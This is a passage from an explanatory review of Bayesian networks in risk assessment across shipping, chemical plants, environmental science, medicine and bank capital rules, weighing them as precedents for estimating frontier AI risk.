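The researchers consider human factors the main cause of accidents, but they took many of their figures on these factors from DNV's study of large passenger ships. Crews and routines on those ships differ from those on a small excursion boat.

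Experts estimated the conditional probabilities on a scale marked at 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, and the researchers entered the median answer in the network's tables. This scale suits common events better than rare ones. Its lowest value was 0.1, but a ship with a 10% chance of grounding on each trip would run aground several times a season. The network's output is therefore more believable as a ranking of factors than as an estimate of how often accidents happen.

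The researchers first checked which factors most affected the grounding estimate. Shallow water and areas that call for special caution affected it most, as sailors would expect. But the researchers describe this check as a repeated process in which the modeller corrects the numbers until the expected results appear. A network adjusted this way will agree with the experts whether or not they are right.

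Vojković and colleagues then checked the network against two real accidents, the only outcomes in the study. The *Zlatni Zal* ran aground in good weather in April 2017, and investigators blamed the captain's recklessness. The *Cicero* ran aground in September 2019 near Splitska vrata, a strait off Split, because of a decision by the person steering. When the researchers entered the conditions from each accident report, the estimated probability of grounding rose by 2 percentage points for the *Zlatni Zal* and by 22 for the *Cicero*. They conclude that the network would have given a warning both times.

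A rise of 2 points is a weak warning. The inputs for the *Zlatni Zal* also included situational awareness on the bridge, which would have been hard to know before the accident. The *Cicero* result is more impressive, but the strait is on the network's list of areas that call for special caution, so other ships passing through in similar weather might well trigger the same alarm. To find out, the researchers would have needed to test the network on voyages that ended safely. As an invented example, suppose one voyage in 10,000 ends in a grounding, and the network warns before every grounding but also before a fifth of safe voyages. It would then give about 2,000 false alarms for each correct one.

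The researchers also ran the network backwards, from the grounding to its likely causes. They looked for factors whose probability rose when they entered the conditions and rose again when they entered the accident. For the *Cicero*, this picked out only navigational error, which fits the official finding. For the *Zlatni Zal*, it picked out seven factors, including human error, mechanical breakdown and poor maintenance, which fits a reckless captain much less closely. Vojković and colleagues call the network's explanations excellent, but they also cite a finding that human factors cause about 68% of groundings. A rule that always blamed human factors would be right about both of two randomly chosen groundings 46% of the time.

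In comments the journal published, the two reviewers of the paper by Vojković and colleagues asked for clearer figures and a longer conclusion, and neither objected to a validation based on two accidents. Some shipping researchers have more data. *Dynamic risk modelling of maritime accidents based on HFACS-PV and Bayesian Networks*, for example, builds its network from reports of accidents in the Dover Strait between 2004 and 2020, although these reports also leave out safe voyages.

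Vojković and colleagues offer their network as support for safety regulation but do not mention a decision that relied on it. They deserve credit for trying to check it, since they say that most researchers in the field stop at sensitivity analysis. They showed that their network, built mostly from opinion and borrowed figures, does not clearly conflict with two accidents.

### Fires that spread from tank to tank

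A domino effect in a chemical plant is a fire or explosion that damages nearby equipment and starts further fires or explosions. In 1984 such a series of gas explosions destroyed a tank farm in Mexico. European law requires operators of chemical plants to account for these chains of events, so they need a way to estimate them.

In *Domino Effect Analysis Using Bayesian Networks*, Khakzad, Khan and colleagues (2013) propose a network that estimates how an accident will spread and how probable each stage is.

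1. The analyst picks the unit where the accident starts and estimates how often it fails, usually from records of leaks and equipment faults.
2. Physical models calculate what reaches each neighbouring unit. A fire gives off heat radiation, and an explosion produces a blast wave and throws fragments. The results depend on the amount and type of material, the distance and sometimes the wind.
3. The analyst compares these loads with the level at which each type of equipment begins to suffer damage, and drops the units that are safe.
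4. A damage model turns each remaining load into a probability of failure, known as the escalation probability. For a tank near a fire, engineers can estimate how long the heated wall will hold and compare this with the time that firefighters need to start cooling it.
5. If the second unit catches fire, the analyst adds its heat to that of the first and repeats the calculation for the units that are still intact.

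Step 5 is where a network is most useful. Two fires together may destroy a tank that would survive either one alone. Take three tanks, A, B and C, with arrows from A to B and from both A and B to C, and invented probabilities. If A burns, B catches fire with probability 0.2. C catches fire with probability 0.05 if only A is burning and 0.4 if both are. The probability that a fire at A reaches C is then

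P(C | A) = 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.12.

Two thirds of that risk (0.08 of the 0.12) comes from cases in which B burns as well. If sprinklers on B cut its probability of catching fire from 0.2 to 0.05, the risk to C therefore also falls, from 12% to about 7%. Firefighters could also use the network to infer causes from effects. If C is on fire and smoke hides B, the probability that B is burning too is 67%. Khakzad and colleagues use this kind of updating to find the most probable path of an accident as information comes in. Their method also allows for common causes.

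The physical models are an advantage over the ship study. Engineers can test parts of the calculation without a full accident at a plant, by burning fuel and measuring the heat at different distances or by heating a steel tank until it fails. The escalation probabilities and the order of events are still uncertain, though. If B and C can each set fire to the other, a network without loops has to fix the order in advance or use separate nodes for successive periods. A later paper by Khakzad Rostami, Amyotte and colleagues, *How to address model uncertainty in the escalation of domino effects?*, describes such modelling as very challenging for both reasons.

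Khakzad and colleagues applied the 2013 method to a hypothetical example and to a case that researchers had already studied. A hypothetical plant has no accident record, and agreement with an earlier analysis would not show that either analysis was right. The applications demonstrate that the network can represent a chain of accidents and update its probabilities. Jackson and colleagues cite the study for a similar reason, that its method can model cascading failures with little data, and it is a sound precedent for representing cascades. But a network of cascading AI failures would not necessarily have good probabilities, because nobody has an equivalent of the heat and blast calculations for the behaviour of attackers or AI agents.

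### One probability for two kinds of uncertainty

Environmental scientists have used Bayesian networks in risk assessment since the 1990s, and increasingly this century. Sahlin, Helle and Perepolkin (2020), in *This Is What We Don't Know*, support the practice but argue that a network can hide how little its builders know. They distinguish variability (the randomness of the world) from epistemic uncertainty (a lack of knowledge). A network can combine the two into one probability, so readers can't tell how much of each it reflects.

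In an invented example, long records establish that a safety valve at plant 1 fails in 10% of years. Plant 2 has a new type of valve, and its engineers think the failure rate is equally likely to be 1% or 19%. Both plants would report a 10% probability of failure next year, even though the failure rate is much less certain at plant 2.

| | Plant 1 | Plant 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of failure next year | 10% | 10% |
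| Probability of at least one failure in ten years | 65% | 49% |
| Probability of failure next year, after one failure this year | 10% | 18% |
| Probability that the true yearly rate is above 15% | Almost zero | 50% |

If a regulator set a limit of 15%, plant 1 would clearly meet it, while plant 2 would have an even chance of exceeding it. Testing the valves would be a better use of money at plant 2, because the result could change the estimate a great deal.

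Sahlin and colleagues sort networks into three types by what their probabilities mean. In an epistemic network, the probabilities are degrees of belief about fixed but unknown facts, such as whether a particular person has been exposed to a chemical. In an aleatory network, they are frequencies, such as the share of summers in which a river runs low on oxygen. A predictive network mixes both kinds of probability in unknown proportions. They cite the Goulburn study when they describe predictive networks as a pragmatic choice for complex forecasts, but they consider these networks less useful for risk assessment and ask anyone who uses one to state openly that it mixes the two kinds.

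The three-node example in the first section has the same problem. Whether the AI model helps novices is an unknown fact, while the probability of an attack in a given year is closer to a frequency. The estimate of 2.2% after a flag combines the two and treats the attack rates of 5% and 1% as exactly known.

As a remedy, Sahlin and colleagues propose placing a network of frequencies inside a larger statistical model that describes how uncertain those frequencies are. They cite a study of fish kills caused by water pollution, in which researchers drew many sets of plausible values for the uncertain quantities and derived a network from each set. The researchers could then report a range for the probability of a fish kill rather than a single number. Sahlin and colleagues extend this approach to six places where a risk assessment may be uncertain.

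| Where the uncertainty lies | What the analyst can do |
|---|---|
| Structure | Build several networks with different nodes or arrows, then average their results or report each one |
| Probabilities in the tables | Give each a distribution or a range and carry it through to the result |
| Expert judgement | Plan the elicitation carefully, and consider a separate network for each expert who disagrees |
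| Data | Rate the quality of each source and model measurement error before building the network |
| Planned safety measures | Look for measures that work under several assumptions about the future |
| Final result | Report both the range and the strength of the evidence behind it |

The row on experts applies to the ship study. Sahlin and colleagues imagine one expert who puts the probability that a pest is present at 5% and another who puts it at 95%. An equal-weight average is 50%, which neither expert believes. Vojković and colleagues entered the median of their experts' answers in each table, so the tables don't show whether the experts agreed. *Addressing the epistemic uncertainty in maritime accidents modelling using Bayesian network with interval probabilities* similarly criticises the use of exact numbers from experts, and uses ranges for ship collisions instead.

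Part of a Bayesian network's appeal is that it gives quick answers about a complicated system, and the full treatment loses some of that speed because it requires building hundreds of versions of the network. The analyst also has to decide which alternative structures to include and how much weight to give each, often by asking the same experts again. Any route to harm that nobody has thought of will be missing from every version. Sahlin and colleagues accept that assessors cannot treat every source of uncertainty, and ask them to list the ones they left out. A reader who sees a range of 0.5% to 8% next to such a list at least knows not to rely on the single estimate of 2.2%.

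### How strong the precedents are

None of the three studies shows that a Bayesian network can give accurate probabilities for rare disasters from little data. Software will calculate an answer from any completed set of probability tables, even if no data went into them, as in the three-node example.

The precedents most like frontier AI also have the weakest evidence of accuracy. The fish study has the best test against outcomes, because it had 949 cases, and even its authors thought the test too easy. The domino model can rely on physics that engineers have measured. The ship study is most like modelling AI misuse, because it drew on experts, a few statistics and figures from a neighbouring field, and had hardly any accidents to work from. Its evidence of accuracy consists of two groundings.

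Jackson and colleagues have stronger support when they recommend networks for laying out how harm could come about and finding the factors that matter most. All three studies used networks this way, and they gave people in each field specific results to dispute. To set a precedent for using the probabilities themselves, researchers would need to publish forecasts and then count what happened. The Goulburn team proposed such a test when it asked for field measurements before and after managers change how they run the river.

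## Medicine: diagnosis, prediction and clinical use

Researchers can check a medical network far more easily than a model of ship groundings, because hospitals treat many patients with the same disease and often find out later what was wrong with them. Medicine also has one of the longest records with Bayesian methods. Most researchers judged the first attempts unsuccessful because computers took too long to finish the calculations. Better algorithms and faster machines later made large networks practical. *A comprehensive scoping review of Bayesian networks in healthcare* (Kyrimi, McLachlan and colleagues, 2021) counts many thousands of publications on Bayesian methods in medicine, but reports very little evidence that doctors use the results.

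### Pathfinder and the lymph nodes

Pathfinder is a program that helps pathologists identify diseases of the lymph nodes from tissue samples. Researchers at Stanford University and the University of Southern California began work on it in 1983. It covers more than 60 diseases, including 27 types of lymphoma, and more than 100 features visible under a microscope.

The pathologist first enters a few striking features, and the program calculates a probability for each disease. It then works out which other feature would be most useful. The pathologist looks for that feature and enters the finding, and the cycle repeats. To keep the calculation manageable, the program chooses each feature as if it were the last one the pathologist would report.

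*An Evaluation of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Pathfinder* (Heckerman and Nathwani, 1991) compares two versions of the program. Both assume that a sample shows only one disease, so a single variable with more than 60 states can represent the diagnosis. This assumption is reasonable for lymph nodes, because two diseases in the same patient almost always affect different nodes or different parts of one node. Pathfinder 1 also assumes that the features are independent given the disease, which its builders knew to be false. Pathfinder 2 has arrows between features that depend on each other.

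A false assumption of independence makes a program count the same evidence twice. Suppose each of two features is five times as likely in one disease as in the others, and the two almost always appear together. Seeing both is then hardly stronger evidence than seeing one, so it should raise the probability of the disease from 10% to about 36%. A program that treats the features as independent multiplies five by five and reports 74%.

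The builders drew many small networks, each for telling a few similar diseases apart, because they did not feel able to judge which features were independent across the whole subject at once. They then used an algorithm to merge the small networks into one, Pathfinder 2, which has 74,854 probabilities. Heckerman devised a shortcut that let the software calculate 61,118 of them from the other 13,736, which Nathwani, the project's expert pathologist, estimated. Pathfinder 2 took about 85 hours to build, compared with 48 for Pathfinder 1, so Nathwani could have spent an average of at most about 22 seconds on each estimate.

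### How the two versions compared

The researchers tested both versions on 53 cases that other pathologists had referred to Nathwani, so the cases were probably harder than average. They took the cases in order from his library and rejected only those without slides or without lymph-node tissue. A pathologist who had recently trained with Nathwani entered the features she saw. Nathwani then viewed the two versions' probabilities in random order, without knowing which was which, and scored from 0 to 10 how well each set matched his own beliefs.

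Pathfinder 2 scored about one point higher on average than Pathfinder 1. If the two versions had been equally good, a larger difference would have had only a 0.7% chance of occurring. Heckerman and Nathwani then examined the 15 cases in which the scores differed by more than 1.5 points, and Pathfinder 2 had done better in 12 of them.

The extra arrows contributed to 8 of the 12 improvements. They helped in only three of those cases because the pathologist had observed features that depended on each other. In the other five, they helped because they had led Nathwani to give better probabilities. For Pathfinder 1, for example, he had to estimate how often large cells have a certain colour in each disease, which meant averaging over several types of cell in his head. For Pathfinder 2, he estimated how common each type of cell was and then what colour each type tended to be. More detailed questions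 can therefore improve an expert's answers, although they take longer to answer.

One improvement came from splitting necrotizing lymphadenitis into two subtypes. In the subtype called Kikuchi's, dead tissue may be absent and plasma cells are never abundant. In the other, dead tissue is always present and plasma cells are sometimes abundant. A sample with abundant plasma cells and no dead tissue therefore rules out both subtypes. Suppose the subtypes are equally common, 40% of Kikuchi's cases lack dead tissue, and 30% of the other cases have abundant plasma cells. Across both subtypes, 20% of cases then lack dead tissue and 15% have abundant plasma cells. A network that lumps the subtypes together and treats the features as independent would give this impossible combination a probability of 0.20 × 0.15, or 3%.

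To judge whether a one-point gain on a ten-point scale justified the extra 37 hours of work, Heckerman and Nathwani then estimated how much worse off a patient would be with the program's diagnosis than with a gold-standard one. They concluded that the second version's benefits outweighed the cost of building it, and that its diagnoses were at least as accurate as Nathwani's.

The scores are weaker evidence than this conclusion suggests, because they measure agreement with Nathwani, who supplied the probabilities. If he was wrong about a disease, the program could repeat his mistake and still score well. He had earlier said that certain clusters of cells never occur in most of the diseases, but then saw some in unexpected places while testing the first version. The test also had fewer cases than the program has diseases, so it could not have covered every disease.

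Pathfinder nevertheless got further into practical use than most medical networks. By 1991 practising pathologists and trainees were using a commercial version called Intellipath. A grant record on Grantome describes plans to measure how much the system helped with diagnosis and to study pathologists' opinions of such software.

### The noisy-OR shortcut

QMR-DT, another network from the same period, covered all of internal medicine, linking about 600 diseases to about 4,000 findings, such as symptoms and test results. A patient in general medicine can have several diseases at once, so each disease needed its own node. A common finding such as fever could have dozens of parents, and the full table for a finding with just 20 yes-or-no parents needs more than a million probabilities.

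The builders therefore used the noisy-OR, the shortcut described in the first section. Under this rule, a finding is absent only if every disease the patient has fails to cause it. Take three diseases, A, B and C, that cause a finding with probabilities 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3. They fail to cause it with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If a patient has all three, the probability of the finding is

1 − 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.93.

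The same three numbers fill the whole table, which would otherwise need eight.

| Diseases present | Probability that none causes the finding | Probability of the finding |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| A | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| A and B | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| A and C | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| B and C | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| A, B and C | 0.07 | 0.93 |

The first row would be wrong for most findings, because no list of diseases covers every cause of a finding such as fever. A fourth number, for unlisted causes, corrects this. If it were 0.05, the first row would rise to 0.05 and the last would barely change. A more serious limit is that an extra disease can only make a finding more likely under this rule. A noisy-OR therefore cannot represent a condition that may suppress a fever by weakening the immune system.

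### What the shortcuts cost

Drury, Barons and Smith (2025), in *Structural Refinement of Bayesian Networks for Efficient Model Parameterisation*, measured how much accuracy such shortcuts lose. They used a probability table from a cardiovascular risk network and treated its values as true. The network's builders had estimated the probabilities from 205,087 health records of working adults in Spain.

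The table gives the probability of anxiety for every combination of depression, high blood pressure, sex and sleep duration. Sleep has three states and the others have two, so there are 24 combinations. Drury and colleagues fitted five simplified versions to this table and added up the errors across the 24 rows. The last column below shows the average error, which is their total divided by 24.

| Method | Probabilities needed | Average error, in percentage points |
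|---|---|---|
| Drop the least useful parent | 12 | 2.7 |
| Combine two parents with a logical rule such as AND | 8 | 2.1 |
| Combine all the parents with one fixed rule | 2 | 5.3 |
| Give each parent its own separate mechanism | 9 | 2.3 |
| Let some parents share a mechanism | 14 | 1.5 |

The noisy-OR is a stricter version of the fourth method, so even its best fit could not improve on the 2.3 points in that row. Combining two parents needed one fewer probability than separate mechanisms and was more accurate by Drury and colleagues' own scores, although they write that separate mechanisms fit better.

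An average error of about two percentage points matters because the probability of anxiety is low in many rows of the table. If the true figure is 5%, an estimate of 3% or 7% is off by two fifths. These are also best-case results, because the researchers searched for the numbers that came closest to a table they already had. Someone who needs a shortcut has no such table and must ask experts for both the numbers and the rule that combines them. If one fixed rule covers all four parents, there are more than eight million rules to choose from.

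Drury and colleagues recommend first asking experts whether any parent matters too little to keep, and then choosing a method separately for each node. Experts find it easier to say which influences are weak or which ones interact than to estimate dozens of probabilities. But their answers determine which effects the network can represent, so a mistake here can do more damage than a few imprecise numbers.

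### Random errors in the probabilities

Nathwani spent 22 seconds or less on each estimate, so the estimates are unlikely to have been precise. In experiments published in 1996, Malcolm Pradhan, Max Henrion and colleagues tested how much such imprecision matters. They added random errors to the probabilities in networks for diagnosing liver and bile diseases, then ran the altered networks on test cases. They measured performance by the average probability that a network gave to the diseases a patient actually had.

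Even large errors reduced performance only modestly. Replacing four levels of severity (absent, mild, moderate and severe) with a yes or no made no significant difference. Performance fell somewhat when patients had diseases that were missing from the network.

Part of the explanation is that a diagnosis usually rests on many findings, which together push the probabilities close to zero or one. Suppose the correct probability of a disease is 99%, or odds of 99 to 1, and errors in the network make the odds three times too high or too low. The network's estimate will be between 97% and 99.7%, and the doctor will reach the same diagnosis. If the correct probability is 31%, the same errors produce anything from 13% to 57%. Random errors also partly cancel out over many findings, whereas an expert who overestimates every probability will push the result in one direction.

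The measure also averaged over many cases, so overestimates in some could offset underestimates in others. A network can therefore remain good at picking out the right disease while its individual probabilities are unreliable, which limits what we can conclude from the result about AI risk thresholds.

Later work found that probabilities of zero are an important exception. In 2013, Agnieszka Oniśko and Marek Druzdzel rounded the probabilities in seven medical networks to coarser and coarser scales, and accuracy hardly suffered as long as no probability became zero. If an expert estimates that 3% of patients with a disease have a certain finding when the true figure is 1%, seeing the finding makes the disease look three times as likely as it should, relative to the alternatives. An estimate of zero would rule the disease out whenever the finding is seen, whatever the other evidence.

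Mistaken zeros had already caused trouble in Pathfinder, where Nathwani had claimed that certain cell clusters never occur in most of the diseases. A zero also makes some estimates seem unnecessary. If dead tissue is always present in cat scratch disease, nobody needs to estimate what else a sample would show without it. When someone later replaces the zero with a small probability, the network needs those estimates, which are easy to forget to add. Heckerman and Nathwani traced one of Pathfinder 2's three worse results to such an oversight.

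### A network for injured patients

More recently, researchers at Queen Mary University of London and trauma surgeons built a network that predicts which badly injured patients will develop coagulopathy, a failure of the blood to clot properly that makes death much more likely. The team used the surgeons' understanding of how injury disrupts clotting to choose the nodes and arrows, and records of earlier patients to estimate the probabilities.

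Previous models predicted the result of a particular clotting test. The Queen Mary network has a node for the condition itself, which no one can observe directly, and separate nodes for the tests, so it can allow for a test that misses the condition or falsely detects it. Data alone would not have led the team to this design, because patient records contain the test results but not the underlying condition.

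The team later reported that the network still predicted well for patients whose records were not used to build it. This is much better evidence than a score from the network's own expert. It doesn't show that patients do better when doctors use the network. Showing that would take a trial comparing treatment with and without it.

### From accurate networks to useful ones

Few medical networks have passed even the first of these tests. In their scoping review, Kyrimi and colleagues narrowed 3,810 search results to 123 papers published between 2012 and 2018. Two reviewers read each paper and looked for what a network needs before doctors can use it.

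| What the paper provided | Papers (out of 123) |
|---|---|
| A clear clinical benefit | 101 |
| An accepted test of accuracy | 94 |
| A structure with a clear medical logic | 42 |
| An interface for users | 12 |
| Evidence of accuracy on other sets of patients | 6 |
| A small study of whether the network could change decisions | 3 |
| A trial of longer-term use | 0 |

The reviewers found no sign that any of the networks was in clinical use. This alone is weak evidence, since researchers usually describe a new network before any hospital has had time to adopt it. The lack of trials and outside tests is stronger evidence, because a hospital has little reason to try a network without them.

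Other researchers would also struggle to run those tests. Only 65 of the papers show the network's complete structure, and only seven give all the probabilities. In 59 papers, the steps for building and checking the network are missing or left for the reader to guess.

Most of these networks also differ from those in shipping or AI risk because their builders had patient data. The probabilities came from data alone in 96 papers and from expert knowledge alone in only six. The review therefore provides much evidence about the gap between accuracy and use, but little about how accurate a network is when experts supply most of its probabilities.

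In 90 papers, researchers used the networks to reason from observations, most often from symptoms to a diagnosis. Only ten papers used them to predict what an intervention such as a treatment would do. Such predictions require arrows that run from real causes to their effects, as in the earlier example of the cold hand and the outside temperature. The analyst also has to remove the arrows that point into the node being changed, because the intervention now sets that node's state.

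### What stops doctors from using them

In a companion paper, Kyrimi, Dube and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian networks in healthcare*, looked for the reasons behind the lack of use. They examined 116 papers describing 111 systems, drawn from the same collection, and sorted the obstacles that the papers mention into six groups:

- inadequate data, such as incomplete records or hospitals that store the same information in different ways;
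- clinicians' resistance to new technology, especially if it interrupts their work or challenges their autonomy;
- a lack of clinical credibility, for example when a model leaves out a well-known risk factor;
- failure to show any effect on clinical decisions;
- poor predictive accuracy;
- no evidence that the model works for other groups of patients.

The list reflects what the builders of networks believed, since the reviewers did not survey doctors. The builders seldom discussed obstacles and rarely connected one with a way to overcome it, though many wrote at length about the benefits their networks could bring. Kyrimi and colleagues think this lack of attention to obstacles is very likely why so much research has led to so little use.

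They also point out that doctors will ignore a system that rarely changes their decisions, however accurate it is. If a network agrees with an experienced doctor in 98 cases out of 100, it can only help in the other two, but the doctor has to enter data for all 100 and then decide in those two whether to trust the network. A less accurate network could be more useful if it helped with cases that doctors find difficult, and accuracy figures alone can't show whether it does.

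The reviewers may have missed some uses of Bayesian networks because they searched academic papers, and companies have commercial reasons not to discuss their software. Marketing material suggested that Babylon, a digital health company that collapsed in 2023, was using Bayesian networks in its research and development. Hospitals may also be using Munin, a system for diagnosing nerve and muscle disorders. The reviewers also excluded the simplest networks, which assume independence as Pathfinder 1 did, and the period they covered began two decades after pathologists started using Intellipath.

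The reviews stop at 2018, so they do not cover what hospitals have adopted since. In 2025, Drury and colleagues still named inadequate data as a major barrier to using Bayesian networks in medicine. They added that researchers often turn to expert judgement even though hospitals routinely collect patient data.

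## Banking: operational losses and capital rules

Banks have less data on ruinous losses than hospitals have on diseases they treat thousands of times, because a bank may suffer such a loss only once. In 2004 banking regulators agreed to let large banks estimate these losses with their own models, and several researchers proposed Bayesian networks for the task. In 2017 the regulators decided to end the arrangement, partly because the banks' models differed so much.

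### Operational risk

Operational risk is the risk that a bank loses money because its procedures, staff or computer systems fail, or because of an outside event such as a flood. It includes fraud, mistyped orders, system crashes and legal costs, but not losses from bad strategy or damage to the bank's reputation.

As with harm from AI misuse, most operational losses at banks are small, but a few are enormous. Past records also go out of date because a bank usually tightens its controls after discovering a fraud, much as an AI developer may add safeguards after an incident.

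Neil, Fenton and Tailor (2005) explain in *Using Bayesian Networks to Model Expected and Unexpected Operational Losses* why loss records alone are a poor basis for prediction. Disasters such as the collapse of Barings, a British bank that one trader bankrupted in 1995, are too rare for statistical analysis. Staff also underreport losses, and other banks' losses may not be relevant. However, the frauds at Barings and later at Allied Irish Banks built up over long periods, and managers could have discovered them in that time. If large losses usually grow this way, small losses and near misses can give warning of them, and banks have many more of these to study.

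### What Basel II asked banks to estimate

A bank's capital is the part of its funding that absorbs losses before depositors or other lenders lose anything. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of regulators from many countries, sets international minimum standards for it. The committee's 2004 agreement, Basel II, gave banks three ways to calculate the capital they needed against operational risk. *A Bayesian Networks Approach to Operational Risk* (2009) summarises them. A bank could hold capital equal to 15% of its gross income, or apply rates of 12% to 18% to its lines of business. It could also build its own model, under the Advanced Measurement Approach (AMA).

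The committee did not say what kind of model to build. *Adios AMA*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net, recalls that in 2001 the supervisors faced a field so new that choosing a method would have meant picking a winner. They specified the result instead. The model had to estimate a loss at 99.9% confidence over one year, meaning an amount that the bank's total operational losses would exceed in only one year in 1,000. It had to draw on four kinds of information:

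- the bank's own past losses;
- relevant losses at other banks;
- scenarios, in which experts estimate the effects of severe but plausible events;
- factors describing the business and its controls, such as staff turnover or the results of audits.

Nobody had enough data to check such an estimate. If a loss has a probability of 1 in 1,000 each year, the probability of seeing at least one in n years is 1 − 0.999^n. For this to reach 95%, n must be at least

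ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,994.

A regulator would therefore need about 3,000 years of records from comparable banks. Ten years of records from 42 banks amount to 420 bank-years, which give only a 34% chance of seeing a single such loss. Even 3,000 bank-years would leave the rate very uncertain. If three such losses occurred in that time, a 95% confidence interval for the rate would run from about 1 in 4,800 to 1 in 340. The calculation also assumes that the years are independent and that the banks stay the same, although a financial crisis can hit many banks at once.

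### How most banks filled the gap

Most banks with their own models used a loss distribution approach. They estimated how many losses occur in a year and how large each one is, then combined the two, usually by simulation. The Basel Committee's *Observed range of practice in key elements of Advanced Measurement Approaches (AMA)* (2009) describes the methods of 42 banks that were using the AMA or preparing to. Thirty-nine of them modeled the number of losses with the Poisson distribution, a standard model for the number of independent events in a given period, but their methods for modeling the size of losses varied much more.

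An invented example shows how much this choice can matter. Suppose a bank has 100 losses a year, half of them above €20,000 and one in a hundred above €1 million. A lognormal curve and a Pareto curve can both match these figures. Under the lognormal curve, the bank has a single loss above about €26 million once in 1,000 years. Under the Pareto curve, that threshold is €1 billion. The survey found banks using both families of curve, and there are too few data near the extreme to tell which is right.

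Banks therefore relied heavily on experts. Among the 31 banks that used scenarios directly in the calculation, scenarios contributed a median of 55% of the capital figure. The median was 84% in Japan and 33% in North America. The committee found no consistent controls against bias in these scenarios.

Banks also differed in how they handled the possibility that large losses happen together. Twelve of the 42 did not model it, and 17 used expert judgement to estimate it. Fifteen used a Gaussian copula, a formula that links separate loss distributions. The committee warned that this formula may underestimate how often extreme losses coincide.

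Some researchers proposed Bayesian methods for combining these sources without a network. *The Structural Modelling of Operational Risk via Bayesian inference* (Shevchenko, 2009) argues that scenario analysis is very subjective alone but powerful when combined with loss data. *The Quantification of Operational Risk using Internal Data, Relevant External Data* (Lambrigger, Shevchenko and Wüthrich, 2007) extends the idea to combine a bank's own losses, other banks' losses and expert opinion. The method revises estimates of how often losses happen and how large they are, and it does not require a diagram of their causes.

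### A network with a common cause

A network can add those causes. *Measuring Operational Risks with Bayesian Belief Networks* was an early proposal to use one for human error and mistakes in processing transactions. The 2005 paper by Neil, Fenton and Tailor gives a worked example with four nodes: the quality of the bank's controls, the number of losses in a year, their size and the total loss. Arrows run from the controls to the number and size of losses, and from those two to the total.

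The first four columns below contain the paper's illustrative numbers. The last column shows the result of applying Bayes' rule to a year with 20 losses, about twice the average.

| Quality of controls | Prior probability | Average losses a year | Average size of a loss | Probability after a year with 20 losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 5% | 0.5 | $5,000 | Almost zero |
| 2 | 11% | 2 | $10,000 | Almost zero |
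| 3 | 22% | 5 | $20,000 | Almost zero |
| 4 | 43% | 10 | $50,000 | 10% |
| 5 | 11% | 15 | $60,000 | 57% |
| 6 | 5% | 25 | $70,000 | 32% |
| 7 (worst) | 3% | 40 | $80,000 | 0.1% |

Neil and colleagues compared this network with one in which the number and size of losses are independent but have almost the same averages. The 99th percentile of total yearly losses, which would be exceeded in one year in 100, was $1.9 million in the independent version and $4.9 million with the common cause. The second figure is higher because weak controls make losses both more frequent and larger.

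The published totals are consistent with multiplying the number of losses in a year by a single loss size, but losses in the same year differ in size. If each loss has its own size, the two figures fall to about $0.9 million and $3.5 million. The common cause then makes the extreme loss almost four times as large, a bigger effect than the published comparison suggests.

The year with 20 losses raises the probability that controls are at one of the three worst levels from 19% to 90%. If controls stay as they are, the expected loss for the following year roughly doubles, from $0.5 million to $1.1 million, but the 99th percentile falls from about $3.5 million to $2.8 million. This is because the bank would expect 40 losses a year under the worst controls, so a year with only 20 almost rules out that level. A bank that set its capital by the 99th percentile could therefore hold less after a bad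 year. The formula is working correctly, but the result depends on the 3% probability that someone assigned to the worst level and on the losses they expected at that level.

The network's table also links small and large losses to the same controls, and only this link lets an analyst draw conclusions about large losses from small ones. If the largest frauds come from trusted employees in otherwise well-run departments, a count of everyday errors will give little warning of them.

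### From examples to banks

Later papers described more detailed networks. In *Modeling operational risk in financial institutions using hybrid dynamic Bayesian networks*, Neil, Häger and Andersen show how a loss event gets past one control after another, with worse financial consequences at each step. The network can represent a weakness that disables several controls at once, such as a shared password, as a common cause. It can also use separate nodes for successive periods to show a loss growing until someone finds it.

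*Modeling Operational Risk With Bayesian Networks* (Cowell, Verrall and Yoon, 2007) uses a fictitious online business to demonstrate four tasks: revising the probabilities of the network's nodes after new evidence, simulating scenarios, updating the probability tables from data, and measuring how well the predictions match events as they happen. The last is especially useful because an analyst can infer from repeated surprises that some part of the network is wrong. But it works best for frequent losses, and a bank could predict those well for decades while misjudging the largest. Jackson and colleagues cite the paper as a precedent for modeling AI risk but, like the hypothetical chemical plant, the online business had no real losses to check the network against.

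At least one network modelled the operations of a real bank department, which handled structured finance (complex loans and securities) at a major Australian bank. Researchers designed it for the manager responsible for the department's operational risk and checked it against the beliefs of risk and operations staff. But they demonstrated its loss forecasts on a hypothetical case, so the project left no record of how its forecasts compared with actual losses. The Basel Committee's 2009 tables on distributions and dependence do not list Bayesian networks, although some banks reported using "other" methods. Networks probably had little, if any, effect on the capital that banks held.

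### Why the committee withdrew the approach

The Basel Committee's *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (2016) proposed to remove the AMA. The committee had reviewed the banks' models and concluded that they were too complex and too different to compare. These problems had made capital requirements vary more between banks and reduced confidence in the figures. Marsh's *The Basel Committee's New Approach to Operational Risk Capital in Banks* (2016), a paper from an insurance broker, also quotes "insufficient capital levels for some banks" as a reason.

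The 2009 survey had already shown how a bank's choices could affect its capital requirement. Some banks divided their losses into fewer than ten categories, while four used more than 1,000. The committee observed that the number of categories could depend as much on the modeller's preferences as on real differences in risk. It also noted that using few categories tends to lower the capital figure, because models usually treat losses within a category as independent. Some banks also capped the size of the losses they entered.

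The withdrawal shows what can happen when firms choose the model that sets their own capital requirement. It is not evidence against Bayesian networks, because most banks used other statistical models. Capital is expensive, so a bank has a reason to prefer the lower of two defensible estimates. The committee's stated reasons did not include deliberate manipulation, and honest modellers could have disagreed just as widely with so little data. Either way, a supervisor could not easily tell a safer bank from one with a more favourable model. An AI developer would have a similar incentive to prefer lower estimates if its own network determined whether it had crossed a risk threshold.

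### The formula that replaced the models

In December 2017 the committee replaced both the AMA and the simpler options with a single formula, set out in the final standard, *Minimum capital requirements for operational risk*. The simpler options had also performed badly. *Should the advanced measurement approach be replaced with the standardized measurement approach* (2016) quotes the committee's finding that capital requirements under these options had stayed level or fallen while operational losses grew more frequent and severe around the financial crisis.

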